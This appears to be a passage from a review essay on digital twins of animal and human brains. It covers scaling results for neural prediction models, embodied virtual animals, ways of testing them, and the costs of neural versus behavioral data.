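To measure the effect of more data, they trained networks of the same size on 8 sessions and on all 323, then tested them on the same mice. The scores below are for a network with about 5 million parameters in its main layers. They are correlations with single, unrepeated responses and are not corrected for noise, so they look much lower than Wang and colleagues' scores.

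| What the network receives | 8 sessions | 323 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons' previous second of activity | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Their previous second and the film | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Activity of 256 other neurons | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Activity of 256 other neurons and the film | 0.27 | 0.35 |

More data helped in every case, but a fortyfold increase brought only moderate gains. Enlarging the network improved results up to about 80 million parameters, but a network of 300 million did hardly any better. Willeke and colleagues conclude that data now limits these models more than size does. They also suspect that the films and images were not varied enough.

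Whether the roadmap's law held is harder to determine, because Willeke and colleagues do not report FEVE or fit a curve of that form. A rough comparison is still possible because the test mice stayed the same, so most of the effect of noise cancels out when one score is divided by another. In the second row of the table, the variance explained (the square of the correlation) rose by about 64 percent. With a slope of 0.15, forty times as much data would raise a core's ceiling from 50 percent to about 64 percent, a relative increase of just over a quarter. For a ceiling that started at 30 percent, the relative increase would be about 43 percent.

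The measured gain is therefore larger than we would expect from the core's slope alone. A better core should also make the readouts easier to learn, which could explain some of the difference. The network also had access to past neural activity, which the law doesn't cover. The general pattern of steady but diminishing returns has held at a much larger scale, but the specific numbers remain untested. Willeke and colleagues suggest that larger and richer datasets might produce sudden new abilities, as they believe happened with language models, but so far their curves show only gradual improvement.

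Models have also become better at predicting responses to unfamiliar stimuli. In a 2023 competition to predict mouse V1 activity, the winning entry scored 0.29 on familiar kinds of film and 0.22 on unfamiliar ones. OmniMouse models have since reached 0.33 and 0.30. Some of the best results came from models trained only on the competition's data, so better model design can improve generalization even without more recordings.

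*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes twins of 438 macaque neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. The researchers kept only neurons whose average recorded response had a correlation above 0.4 with the model's predictions. In V1, 84 percent of the recorded neurons met this threshold, compared with 52 percent in V4. This fits the roadmap's expectation that later regions are harder to model, although other differences between the V1 and V4 models may have contributed. For example, the V4 models used a fixed core from a network trained to recognize objects in photographs and learned only the readouts from the monkey recordings.

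Borrowing a core in this way greatly reduces the recording needed, but better vision models alone are unlikely to supply a perfect core. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* compares more than 600 models with eight sets of brain data, ranging from electrode recordings to fMRI. Models match the brain data better as they train on more data with more computing power, but the improvement levels off for every type of recording.

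### What a sensory twin leaves out

Two digital twins can predict neural responses equally well and still work differently inside. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight network designs on the same recordings from three freely moving mice. They then froze the networks, showed them stripes at eight angles and trained a simple classifier to identify the angle from each network's internal features. Two of the designs had almost identical prediction scores, 0.527 and 0.533, but the classifier was right 78 percent of the time with one and 61 percent with the other. Across the eight designs, better predictors did tend to have more informative features, so the prediction score is still useful. But researchers who use a twin to study how the brain makes perception robust might reach different conclusions depending on which design they examine.

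FEVE also counts all variation in neurons' responses between repeats of the same picture as noise, though much of it comes from the rest of the brain. Willeke and colleagues found that their model could predict a second of activity about as well from the neurons' activity in the previous second as from the film. Information about other neurons improved the predictions further, even when the model already had the film. A twin with a perfect FEVE could therefore miss much of what its neurons do. Running speed and pupil size are useful signs of an animal's internal state, but they can't distinguish hunger from fear or show what the animal remembers.

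Current twins don't learn from experience either, because their weights stay fixed after training. A real mouse, by contrast, may respond differently to a film after learning that a certain image means food. Mineault and colleagues describe the twins they consider feasible as static snapshots assembled from several animals. They expect models of learning, or of one particular individual, to need more data, but they can't say how much.

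The mouse models also leave out most of the brain. They cover parts of the visual cortex, mainly its excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and none of the deeper regions involved in drives and emotions. Even a model of the human visual cortex is a distant goal, because surgeons rarely place electrodes there. Mineault and colleagues suggest starting with a model trained on macaques and adjusting it with noninvasive human recordings. They consider this more practical than training on fMRI alone, because each point in an fMRI scan averages tens of thousands of neurons, and many quite different models fit such data equally well.

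## Modeling brain, body and behavior together

A sensory twin works in one direction: a picture goes in and predicted neural responses come out. In a living animal those responses also move the body, and the movement changes what the animal senses next. An embodied twin is meant to reproduce the whole loop. Mineault and colleagues adapt their definition from Sandberg and Bostrom. The state x(t) includes the animal's neural activity and the position, speed and load of its limbs. Given the state at the present time T₀, a successful twin makes a prediction x̂(t) that stays within some error ε of the real state:

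|x̂(t) − x(t)| < ε for all t > T₀

Nobody can measure the whole state, so modelers usually give the twin measurements from several recent moments instead of one. For example, it takes two snapshots of a leg to show which way it is moving.

### How to build one

The main component is a next-step model, which works much like a language model. It uses recent neural activity, and sometimes behavior and stimuli, to predict what comes a fraction of a second later. It can then use its own prediction as input to predict the moment after that. Modelers call a chain of such predictions a rollout.

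A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Brain recordings have no obvious equivalent, so modelers have to choose one. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (Fatehmanesh Vegas, Gornet and colleagues, 2025) uses a token for each neuron at each time step, made from the neuron's activity and its position in the brain, plus one token for the stimulus. The network first relates the neurons to each other at a single moment, then relates each neuron to its own past. Comparing every neuron with every other would take too much computing power, so the network sorts neurons into clusters and compares them within each cluster.

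Recordings from different animals also have to be combined. This is easiest in the roundworm, where researchers can identify each of about 300 neurons in every individual. Larval zebrafish have about 100,000 neurons, and a neuron in one fish has no exact counterpart in another. In *Deep probabilistic model synthesis enables unified modeling of whole-brain neural activity*, Bishop, Hesselink and colleagues (2026) use each neuron's location in a standard brain atlas to make a first guess at its role, then correct the guess with data from that fish.

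They first tried this on 100 simulated brains, each with half its neurons silent and with data covering only part of the range of behavior. Models fitted to one brain at a time did worse than guessing the average when tested on the full range, while models fitted to all the brains together explained 95 percent of the variance. This was close to a best case, because the simulated brains had the structure the method assumes. But pooling also improved the models of eight real zebrafish.

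The twin then needs a simulated body and environment. Modelers build its bones, joints and muscles from scans and dissections, and a physics engine calculates how they move and what they touch. Pose-tracking software extracts real animals' movements from video so that modelers can make the virtual body copy them. Some senses are much easier to simulate than others. A virtual camera in place of each eye gives a rough version of a fly's vision, but smell is difficult to simulate, and a rat's whiskers are hard even to track.

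Finally, the twin trains in its simulated world on tasks that are rare in the recordings. Mineault and colleagues compare this to how developers turn a text predictor into a chatbot. The simulated world will never match the real one exactly, so some of what the twin learns there may be wrong.

### The virtual rat

The models built so far each cover part of this plan. *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one, a virtual rat from Harvard and DeepMind trained to move like real rats. The researchers filmed freely moving rats with six cameras while recording neurons in the motor cortex or the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region that also helps control movement. Software tracked 23 points on each rat's body and fitted a skeleton to them. The skeleton could move in 74 independent ways, and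 the virtual rat's neural network could control 38 of them.

Fifty times a second, the network received the current state of the virtual body and the path that the real rat's body had taken over the next fraction of a second. It then had to work out the joint forces that would produce the same movement. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the real rat's movements closely. After training on 847 five-second clips, it imitated movements that weren't in those clips, so the researchers could run it on all 607 hours of their recordings.

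The researchers didn't use the neural data in training, but the network's internal activity still predicted the activity of the recorded neurons better than any measured feature of the rats' movements did. Networks that imitated the rats better also tended to match the neural data better. When the researchers changed the simulated body's total mass or the relative mass of its head, imitation often got worse, and in many networks so did the match to the neurons. The team later fixed a bug that had excluded many cells, which raised the number of neurons from 2,092 to 3,831 and left the conclusions unchanged (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2025, *Author Correction*).

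The result is good evidence that a network can come to resemble part of the brain when it has to solve the same problem with a similar body. It gives some support to the idea that embodiment narrows the set of possible systems, though only for motor control. The virtual rat never decides what to do, because the recording of the real rat always provides its next movements. Even with this guidance, its position gradually drifted, and the researchers had to reset it whenever it strayed too far. An earlier version learned several tasks by reinforcement learning and chose its own actions. But according to *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019), it had no smell, hearing or whiskers, and its tasks required little memory or decision-making.

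### Zebrafish, worms and flies

Larval zebrafish are the only vertebrates in which researchers can currently record single neurons across the whole brain. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in one fish for two hours while the fish, its head held still in a virtual reality setup, saw nine kinds of visual stimulus. In the benchmark, models predict the next half minute of activity from either the last few seconds or the last few minutes.

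Most models beat two simple baselines, one that predicts a neuron's recent average and another that predicts its usual response to the current stimulus. But with a few seconds of context, only 53 of 120 model runs beat the stimulus baseline at the end of the half-minute forecast. Models that combined information from different neurons showed no clear advantage over models that predicted each neuron from its own past, except for one that worked directly on the microscope video and did best with short context. This is a reason to doubt that the models had learned how neurons affect each other. A system described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) later wrote a model that beat all the earlier ones on *ZAPBench*, except when predicting a single step ahead.

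Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues also included stimuli and behavior in their model, and tested it on a fish it had not been trained on. A second network predicted the fish's behavior from brain activity at four moments. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.42 with the actual behavior, so they explained about 18 percent of the variance. The researchers then searched for activity patterns that would make the model produce new behaviors, but did not test them in real fish. The model has no simulated body, so its predicted movements can't change the stimuli it receives.

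Worm models have a similar gap. Zanichelli and colleagues describe next-step models trained on recordings from 284 worms, in which doubling the data cut the error by about 36 percent. Those models include neither senses nor behavior. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model that translates neural activity into the worm's changing shape. The model's postures look just like real ones, and it predicted the worm's movements and changes of behavior well, though not exactly, on a recording kept out of training. Each experiment recorded only some of the neurons, so the researchers had to simplify the neural part of the model.

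For flies, simulated bodies are further along than models trained on brain recordings. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) reviews several simulated flies, including FlyBody, which learned to move by imitation, as the virtual rat did. The paper reserves the term "neuromechanical digital twin" for a model of one particular animal that is continuously updated with measurements from it. None of the models described here meets that standard. Simulated bodies are still crude. Many are made of rigid parts, and modelers often have to guess properties such as muscle strength.

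### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

In a rollout, the model's mistakes become part of its input. Suppose each step adds one unit of new error and multiplies the existing error by λ. After n steps the total is

1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹ = (λⁿ − 1) / (λ − 1)

If each simulated step adds one unit of error and multiplies the existing error by λ, the total after 100 steps is about 2,600 units when λ is 1.05, but never exceeds 20 when λ is 0.95. Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues found that their model's error grew more slowly than the number of steps, which suggests that zebrafish activity, or at least their model of it, is closer to the second case. But stability alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that quickly settled into average activity would also be stable.

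Unrecorded neurons cause a different kind of error. Schons reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the largest recordings with single-cell resolution cover about 80 percent of the neurons in a larval zebrafish and 50 percent in the worm, but only 2 percent in a mouse, 1 percent in a fruit fly and almost none in a human. If an unrecorded neuron makes neuron A fire and then, a moment later, neuron B, a model trained only on recordings of A and B will probably learn that A drives B. Its predictions will be fine until something affects A alone. If a researcher silences A, for example, B will keep firing in the animal but stop in the model.

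Recording every neuron wouldn't necessarily solve this. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, using a simulated zebrafish. They knew its wiring exactly and could record everything, and the circuit they tried to recover had only 36 units. They trained models on the fish's responses to three kinds of moving pattern and kept a fourth for testing. An AI system wrote and refined hundreds of candidate models, and the best one beat all the standard forecasting methods on the familiar patterns. But it failed on the fourth, and the connections it had learned were wrong.

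The researchers then ran the search again with information about which connections existed, but not how strong they were or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. This time the model could handle the fourth pattern and recovered most of the missing details. Models also needed the fish's visual input. Without it, even the true circuit predicted worse than a baseline that continued the recent average. A benchmark based on past activity alone could therefore rank a wrong model above the right one.

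These results are awkward for low-fidelity emulation, because part of a wiring diagram fixed the model. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), another roadmap, proposes embodied twins based on connectomes. The alternative to using a wiring diagram is to stimulate neurons, which helps separate causes from correlations. Researchers have begun to do this throughout the worm's nervous system, but Mineault and colleagues expect it to be much harder in larger animals.

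Rare situations are another problem. Self-driving cars, for example, can fail in circumstances that hardly ever appear in their training data. Similarly, a mouse may never meet a predator while researchers are recording it. They can put a predator in the virtual world, but they still don't know how that mouse would respond. If they use reinforcement learning to train the twin's response, it will learn whatever behavior they reward.

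### Eon Systems' simulated fly

In 2026 the San Francisco startup Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly that walked around, cleaned its antennae and ate simulated banana. Wright explains in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* that a digital copy of a fruit fly's connectome, with about 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, drives the body. The fly is a map-based emulation rather than a low-fidelity one. Eon's cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross called it a copy of a biological brain and "not a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology".

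According to Eon, the simulated neurons match the firing of real ones with 95 percent accuracy. The largest single-cell recordings cover about 1 percent of a fly's neurons, so this figure can't come from comparing the two brains neuron by neuron. Realistic behavior in a short video is not strong evidence either, because the virtual rat also moves realistically and has no connectome. Davy Deng points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have the worm's complete wiring diagram but have not managed to emulate its brain activity. He concludes that wiring alone doesn't contain enough information.

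The independent scientists Wright cites focused mostly on consciousness. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, called it "a category error" to infer subjective experience from a simulation of a conscious system. Wright also cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth's argument that a computer simulating a rainstorm doesn't get wet inside. Friston also doubts that anyone could fully simulate the human connectome, because its connections are always changing. These objections concern Eon's hopes of uploading human minds, not how accurately it has simulated the fly. The company plans to simulate a whole mouse connectome, with about 70 million neurons, within two years. In late 2025, the largest piece of rodent brain that anyone had imaged in enough detail for this was about one cubic millimeter.

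### Weather, climate and the embodied Turing test

Mineault and colleagues compare two ways of judging a twin to forecasting the weather and forecasting the climate. A weather test checks whether the twin predicts what the animal will do next, for example by measuring the error in the angle of each limb or the activity of each neuron. Even an excellent twin will eventually fail such a test, because brains are close to chaotic and no virtual environment is a perfect copy. Over longer periods, a climate test is fairer. It checks whether the twin matches long-run statistics, such as how often the animal grooms and which patterns of neural activity tend to occur.

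One way to compare climates is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the real animal spends a share P(i) of its time on activity i, and the twin spends Q(i), then

D = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

This is zero when the shares are identical. But a virtual mouse could score zero and still groom when a real one would flee, so the choice of statistics matters.

Models can also rank differently on the two kinds of test. If a neuron fires in bursts at unpredictable times, predicting a flat line may give the lowest average error, though no real neuron behaves like that. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that the average error used in *ZAPBench* captures little about the statistics of brain activity, and they suggest adding measures of how realistic the predictions are.

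The embodied Turing test, which Anthony Zador and 26 other researchers proposed in 2023, applies the climate idea to behavior. A virtual animal passes if observers can't distinguish it from a living one in a virtual environment. A virtual beaver would have to act like a beaver, but it wouldn't have to do exactly what one real beaver did next. The test is also meant to include environments the virtual animal wasn't trained in. Artificial judges could make the test easier to run, but a virtual animal optimized against such a judge might learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of becoming more lifelike.

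A model with the wrong internal workings could pass all three tests in familiar conditions. The simulated zebrafish study showed this for short-term prediction. A program with no model of the brain could get most of the climate statistics right by replaying shuffled clips of a real animal. The embodied Turing test examines only behavior, so any controller that moves the body convincingly will pass. Unfamiliar conditions make each test harder, and the fourth pattern did expose the wrong zebrafish model, but a wrong model might still cope with the new conditions the testers chose. A more direct check is to silence or stimulate the same neurons in the animal and the twin and compare their responses.

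## How much recording is needed and what it costs

Most of the models described so far improved with more recordings, but each further gain took much more data than the last. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues surveyed three online archives and some large separate datasets, and found around 100,000 hours of freely available neural recordings. The largest share came from people with epilepsy, who may spend a week in the hospital with electrodes inside their skulls so that doctors can monitor their seizures.

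One count of single-neuron recordings in animals found about 3.3 million neuron-hours, the number of neurons multiplied by the hours of recording. Ten datasets, mostly from zebrafish and mice, held more than 94 percent of the neuron-hours in the main archive. A few datasets can dominate because some methods record so many cells. The two-hour zebrafish recording behind *ZAPBench* amounts to about 143,000 neuron-hours, compared with fewer than 200 for the 596 human neurons that Zanichelli and colleagues mention.

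Neuron-hours can be a misleading measure, however. A microscope that films a million neurons could match the 2024 total in under three and a half hours, but a model trained on that recording would be based on only one mouse in one situation.

### Larger human collections

The largest collections of human neural recordings are EEG. For *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), researchers tried to gather as much public EEG as possible, collecting about 92,000 hours from 514 datasets and keeping 79,910. Part of the increase since 2024 comes from a more complete count, because some of the archives are older than the roadmap. Nearly two-thirds of the hours come from two clinical sources, Temple University Hospital and the I-CARE collection of intensive-care recordings.

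Some public data cannot be freely redistributed. Shahi, Aristimunha and Delorme (2026), in *EEGDash Corpus*, examined the 61,415 hours of recordings behind an EEG model called REVE and found that over 80 percent came from four restricted clinical archives. They repackaged 14,075 hours from 7,272 people that anyone can redistribute, then trained the same model on this smaller set. With its weights frozen, the new model scored 0.331 on seven classification tasks, compared with 0.333 for the original, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With further training on each task, the new model did somewhat worse than the original, scoring 0.273 against 0.301 when the researchers tested both in the same way.

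The smaller set did so well partly because research caps have many more electrodes than clinical ones, so it has 23 percent of the hours but about 79 percent of the data the model processes. Variety also matters. The best model in *LaBraM at Scale* was trained on a varied collection of 49,628 hours rather than the largest collection, which added mostly intensive care recordings. The researchers also estimated that performance peaked near 22,000 hours for a network with 5.8 million parameters and near 40,000 hours for one with 46 million. These estimates are for classification tasks such as identifying sleep stages, so they don't show how many hours an emulation would need.

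Companies have private collections that may be much larger. *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Israeli company Hemispheric trained a model on 250,000 hours of recordings from more than 100,000 people. Hemispheric's own headset test takes 15 minutes, so either many people took it repeatedly or much of the data came from other recordings. The San Francisco startup Conduit spent six months recording thousands of people in a basement to train models that turn thoughts into text, according to Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*. Makers of consumer headbands have tens of millions of hours in total, according to an investigation by the journal *Science* described in Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*.

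Other projects record a few people for much longer. In *LibriBrain*, Özdogan, Landau and colleagues (2025) collected more than 50 hours of MEG from one person, which they describe as the largest single-person MEG dataset for decoding speech. In 2026, Meta recorded nine volunteers typing for ten hours each, about 22,000 sentences in total.

| Collection | Method | Hours | People | Average hours per person |
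|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer headbands, all companies | EEG | Tens of millions | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hemispheric | Mainly EEG | 250,000 | Over 100,000 | Up to 2.5 |
| Largest collection in *LaBraM at Scale* | EEG | 79,910 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Shahi and colleagues | EEG | 14,075 | 7,272 | 1.9 |
| Conduit | Several noninvasive methods | About 10,000 | Thousands | A few at most |
| Meta | MEG | 90 | 9 | 10 |
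| Özdogan and colleagues | MEG | Over 50 | 1 | Over 50 |

None of these collections resolves single neurons. The US government's archives for its BRAIN Initiative had reached nearly 12 petabytes by August 2025, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Inventing the Future* (2025). But the archives also hold data on cell types, molecules and wiring, so their size is a poor measure of how much brain activity has been recorded.

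### How fast recordings are growing

Mineault and colleagues also estimated, from studies published since 1990, that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubled every 5.2 years for electrodes and every 1.6 years for imaging. At these rates, the number grows about 4-fold per decade for electrodes and 76-fold for imaging. They predicted that by 2035, electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons would be commonplace and imaging would reach 10 million neurons.

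Schons thinks that a recording of the whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever. That is much later than a simple extrapolation of the imaging trend would imply. Researchers have already imaged a million of the mouse brain's roughly 70 million neurons, and if the trend continued, six more doublings would nearly close the gap in about ten years.

The estimates differ so much partly because the number of neurons is only one requirement. In an essay for Asimov Press, Schons assumes that a good recording would measure each neuron 200 times a second, or 14 billion measurements a second for the whole mouse brain. Filming a million neurons 20 times a second yields 20 million, one 700th of that. Microscopes also can't image deep into a mouse's brain. And a trend in the number of neurons recorded doesn't show whether the signals are getting noisier.

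The outlook for humans is much worse because researchers must use electrodes to record single neurons. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and can distinguish roughly 300 to 1,200 neurons, according to Schons. At the historical rate of improvement for electrodes, going from 1,000 neurons to 86 billion would take about 137 years.

Longer recordings are a more realistic way to get human data. An implant that recorded 1,000 neurons for eight hours a day would produce about 2.9 million neuron-hours in a year, nearly as much as all the animal data in the 2024 survey. But it would record the same 1,000 neurons every day, in one small part of one person's brain.

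### How many neurons are enough

A modeler may not need to record every neuron, because many of them are active together. If the activity of 1,000 neurons rises and falls together, one number describes it at each moment, so it has one dimension. It has 20 dimensions if the neurons form 20 groups that vary independently. The number of dimensions sets a rough minimum for how many neurons to record. In practice a modeler needs more, because individual neurons are noisy and a sample from one region can miss patterns elsewhere.

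Mineault and colleagues estimated this number by looking for patterns shared by separate groups of neurons. If a pattern in one half of the cells reliably predicts activity in the other half, it is unlikely to be noise. They found about 30 dimensions in the roundworm, which has about 300 neurons, and hundreds in the larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000. For the mouse, their extrapolations from different datasets ranged from about 10,000 to 1 million.

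The estimates for the mouse vary so widely because the number of dimensions keeps growing as researchers record more neurons. It roughly follows a power law:

D = kNᵅ

Here D is the number of dimensions, N is the number of recorded neurons, and k and α are fitted to the data. Across the datasets that Mineault and colleagues analyzed, α ranged from 0.5 for one zebrafish recording to 0.91 for one set of mouse recordings. Extrapolating from 10,000 neurons to the mouse's 70 million, a factor of 7,000, multiplies the predicted number of dimensions by about 84 if α is 0.5 and by about 3,200 if α is 0.91.

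The estimates also depend on what the animals were doing. The low estimate for the mouse comes from spontaneous activity, while the dataset behind the high estimate also includes responses to images. Mineault and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the difference. A varied set of images can evoke many more patterns of activity in the visual cortex than running in the dark does. More varied natural behavior might raise the estimate further.

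A recording also can't reveal more dimensions than it has time points. At ten measurements a second, two hours of recording provide only 72,000 time points. Observing a million dimensions directly would take at least 28 hours, so the high estimate depends on the power law continuing far beyond the data.

If the low estimate is correct, current microscopes already record enough neurons to capture the main patterns, at least in the regions they can reach. Capturing them would take at least a million neurons if the high estimate is correct, and sparse electrodes would miss most of them. A low-fidelity model may not need every pattern, since some are probably irrelevant to behavior, but nobody can yet tell which.

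### Bits per dollar

Even useful brain data has to be weighed against cheaper behavioral data. Mineault and colleagues propose comparing the two by bits per dollar, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. They cite an estimate that many kinds of human behavior, such as typing and playing games, convey at most about 10 bits per second, while speech conveys about 39. Because behavior is cheap to collect online and often less noisy than brain data, they call matching it "a high bar".

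Researchers on brain-computer interfaces have measured how much information they can decode from a brain. If a person chooses among N equally likely options and the decoder is right with probability P, a standard formula gives the number of bits per choice:

B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

A decoder that is right 80 percent of the time with four options gets about 0.96 bits per choice, compared with 2 bits for a perfect decoder. Multiplying the bits per choice by the number of choices per second gives the rate in bits per second. The rates below are among the highest that Mineault and colleagues found in 2024.

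| Method | Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted electrodes | Speech | 8.69 and 13.33 |
| Implanted electrodes | Moving a cursor | 8.00 |
| Implanted electrodes | Handwriting | 6.56 |
| fMRI | Text | 6.95 |
| fMRI | Identifying what a person saw | 3.24 |
| EEG | Choosing among flickering targets | 16.86 |
| EEG | Free spelling | 1.31 |
| Functional ultrasound | Intended movement | 0.087 |

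The highest rate, which comes from EEG, is the least useful for emulation. Each target on the screen flickers at its own frequency, and activity in the visual cortex follows the flicker of whichever target the person is looking at. The decoder only has to detect a frequency that the experimenters chose, and a camera pointed at the person's eyes could provide much of the same information. Without the flickering targets, EEG yields far less than 10 bits per second. Implants can reach the benchmark for speech, and fMRI comes fairly close.

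More recent experiments confirm the large difference between methods. In *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) decoded sentences typed by 35 volunteers. Their model got an average of 29 percent of characters wrong with MEG and 65 percent with EEG. If we apply the formula to 27 equally likely characters, MEG provides about 2.5 bits per character and EEG about 0.8. Both figures are too high because real letters are not equally likely, but they are still useful for comparison with a keyboard. A keyboard costs almost nothing and, with no decoding errors, provides 4.8 bits per character on the same basis.

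Decoding text from neural recordings is valuable to people who can't type, but researchers who want to train a model on what people type should record the typing directly.

### What decoded bits leave out

At 10 bits per second, an hour of data contains 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. The 100,000 hours in the 2024 survey would provide about 450 megabytes. Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes, about 130,000 times as much data.

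That comparison overstates the advantage of text because many of the letters in text are predictable. English has roughly one bit of information per character, so the 60 terabytes contain about 7.5 terabytes of information, which reduces the ratio to about 17,000. Even at that ratio, brain recordings cannot replace text as the main source of a model's knowledge.

A model might still learn more from neural recordings than these figures suggest. The decoding rate counts only what the experimenters asked the person to communicate. The answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit, but the recording may also reflect how hard the person found the question, what they thought of first and whether they nearly changed their mind. Distillation has the same advantage over training on final answers alone. The low rate for functional ultrasound is also partly due to the task, because a choice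 between a few movements can't convey much however good the recording is.

Counting the raw data would instead overestimate the useful information. Shahi and colleagues' 14,075 hours take up 3.6 terabytes, or about 256 megabytes per hour. That is 57,000 times the 4.5 kilobytes per hour produced by a rate of 10 bits per second. But nearby electrodes record much the same signal, and much of the rest is muscle activity, electrical interference and brain activity unrelated to what the modeler wants to know. The useful amount is somewhere between these figures and depends on what the model has to learn.

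A better measure would be the information that brain data adds to behavior. If T is what the model should learn, N is the neural recording and B is the behavior, this is the conditional mutual information

I(T; N | B)

A neural recording adds no information about which characters someone typed, since the keyboard log already gives every character. It could add a lot about a motive that someone conceals, even if the decoder is slow. How much it adds is hard to measure, because researchers need to know the true motive to find out how much the recording reveals about it.

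### What human recordings cost

Published prices are patchy, so any estimate for people has to rely partly on assumptions. The cost of a dataset depends on how many people take part and how many hours they spend:

cost = n × (f + h × r)

Here n is the number of people, h is the hours from each, r is the cost of each additional hour, and f is the fixed cost of recruiting and preparing each person.

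Suppose that in late 2026 an hour of fMRI costs $700, with $600 for the scanner (roughly what American universities charge researchers) and $100 for the participant and staff. Suppose also that laboratory EEG costs $100 an hour and online behavioral data $15 an hour. Fixed costs might be $200 per person for fMRI and $50 for EEG. An implant could easily cost $100,000 including surgery, plus $100 for each hour of recording. These are round numbers, and the implant figure is the least certain. They exclude the cost of buying equipment and training the model.

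| Data | 100 hours from each of 10 people | 1 hour from each of 1,000 people | Bits per dollar with 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online behavior | $15,000 | $15,000 | 2,400 |
| EEG | $100,500 | $150,000 | 47 |
| fMRI | $702,000 | $900,000 | 36 |
| Implant | $1.1 million | $100.1 million | 44 |

The last column uses 10 bits per second for behavior, 1.31 for EEG, 6.95 for fMRI and 13.33 for implants. On these assumptions, online behavior provides at least 50 times as much information per dollar as any of the recordings. If scanners cost half as much, behavior would still provide more than 30 times as much information per dollar as fMRI, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact prices.

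Hemispheric's funding provides a rough check on the EEG figure. If the company had spent all of the $52 million it raised on its 250,000 hours of recordings, each hour would have cost about $210. It presumably also paid for engineers and computing, so $100 an hour is plausible.

With noninvasive methods, recording many people instead of a few changes the cost only modestly, so the choice can depend on the model's purpose. A model of one particular person needs many hours of recording from that person. Mineault and colleagues recommend at least ten hours, and ideally hundreds, because brain signals are noisy. They point to the Courtois NeuroMod project, which scanned people while they watched six seasons of the TV show *Friends*, or roughly 50 hours. At $700 an hour, that would cost about $35,000 per person. A model of people in general needs more variety and can average out some of the noise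 across brains.

It may also be possible to share most of the cost between people. The startup Alljoined trained a model on EEG from many people looking at pictures, then adjusted it to a new person. Alljoined's *Toward accessible, real-time brain decoding* (2026) reports that recognizable reconstructions of the pictures began to appear after 15 minutes of data from the new person, which would cost $75 at the rates above, including setup. The shared core of a sensory twin uses the same principle, but reconstructing a picture someone is looking at requires far less knowledge of the person than predicting their decisions.

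The fixed cost of implants makes it unaffordable to record large numbers of people, but longer recordings quickly lower the hourly cost. It is $1,100 with 100 hours from each person and $200 with 1,000 hours. Since people normally get these implants as part of medical treatment or a clinical trial, someone else may pay for the surgery. The modeler's cost would then fall to $100 an hour, or about 480 bits per dollar, which is still only a fifth of the figure for online behavior.

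### What animal recordings cost

In October 2025, Schons estimated that an hour of neural activity from single-neuron recordings in animals costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, mostly for equipment and research rather than recording time. At $10,000 an hour, the 26 hours that Mineault and colleagues projected would be needed for a good model of neurons in macaque V4 would cost $260,000. That sum would cover the readouts but not necessarily a good core.

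Wiring diagrams cost far more. The MICrONS project spent $100 million on its cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, most of it on the wiring diagram. Schons thinks better methods could reduce the cost to $0.5 million to $5 million per cubic millimeter. He plans to collect two such volumes from each mouse, record each for about ten hours, and train a model on the results to predict activity from structure. He suggests reviewing progress after 10, 25 and 50 mice.

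Recording from 50 mice would cover a total of 100 cubic millimeters and cost $50 million to $500 million. The dataset would contain 1,000 cubic-millimeter-hours (volume multiplied by recording time). Schons can't say whether a working prototype would need 100, 1,000 or 10,000 cubic-millimeter-hours. With the same design, 10,000 would cost $500 million to $5 billion.

A strictly low-fidelity project would skip the map and save most of this money. The 2024 workshop estimated that a low-fidelity mouse would cost at least $20 million. At $10,000 an hour, $20 million would buy 2,000 hours of recording, with nothing left for modeling. That is more than enough for a sensory twin by the roadmap's projections, but there is no comparable projection for an embodied twin, so it is unknown whether it would be enough for a whole mouse.

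### When brain data could still be worth the price

Mineault and colleagues see two situations in which brain data could be better value than behavioral data. One is when behavior doesn't reveal the information at all. People find it hard to label complex emotions or explain how they avoided a car accident, and they may have reasons to hide malice or flattery. If behavior provides no information about such a state, even a slow brain decoder could be worthwhile, although behavioral data is cheaper.

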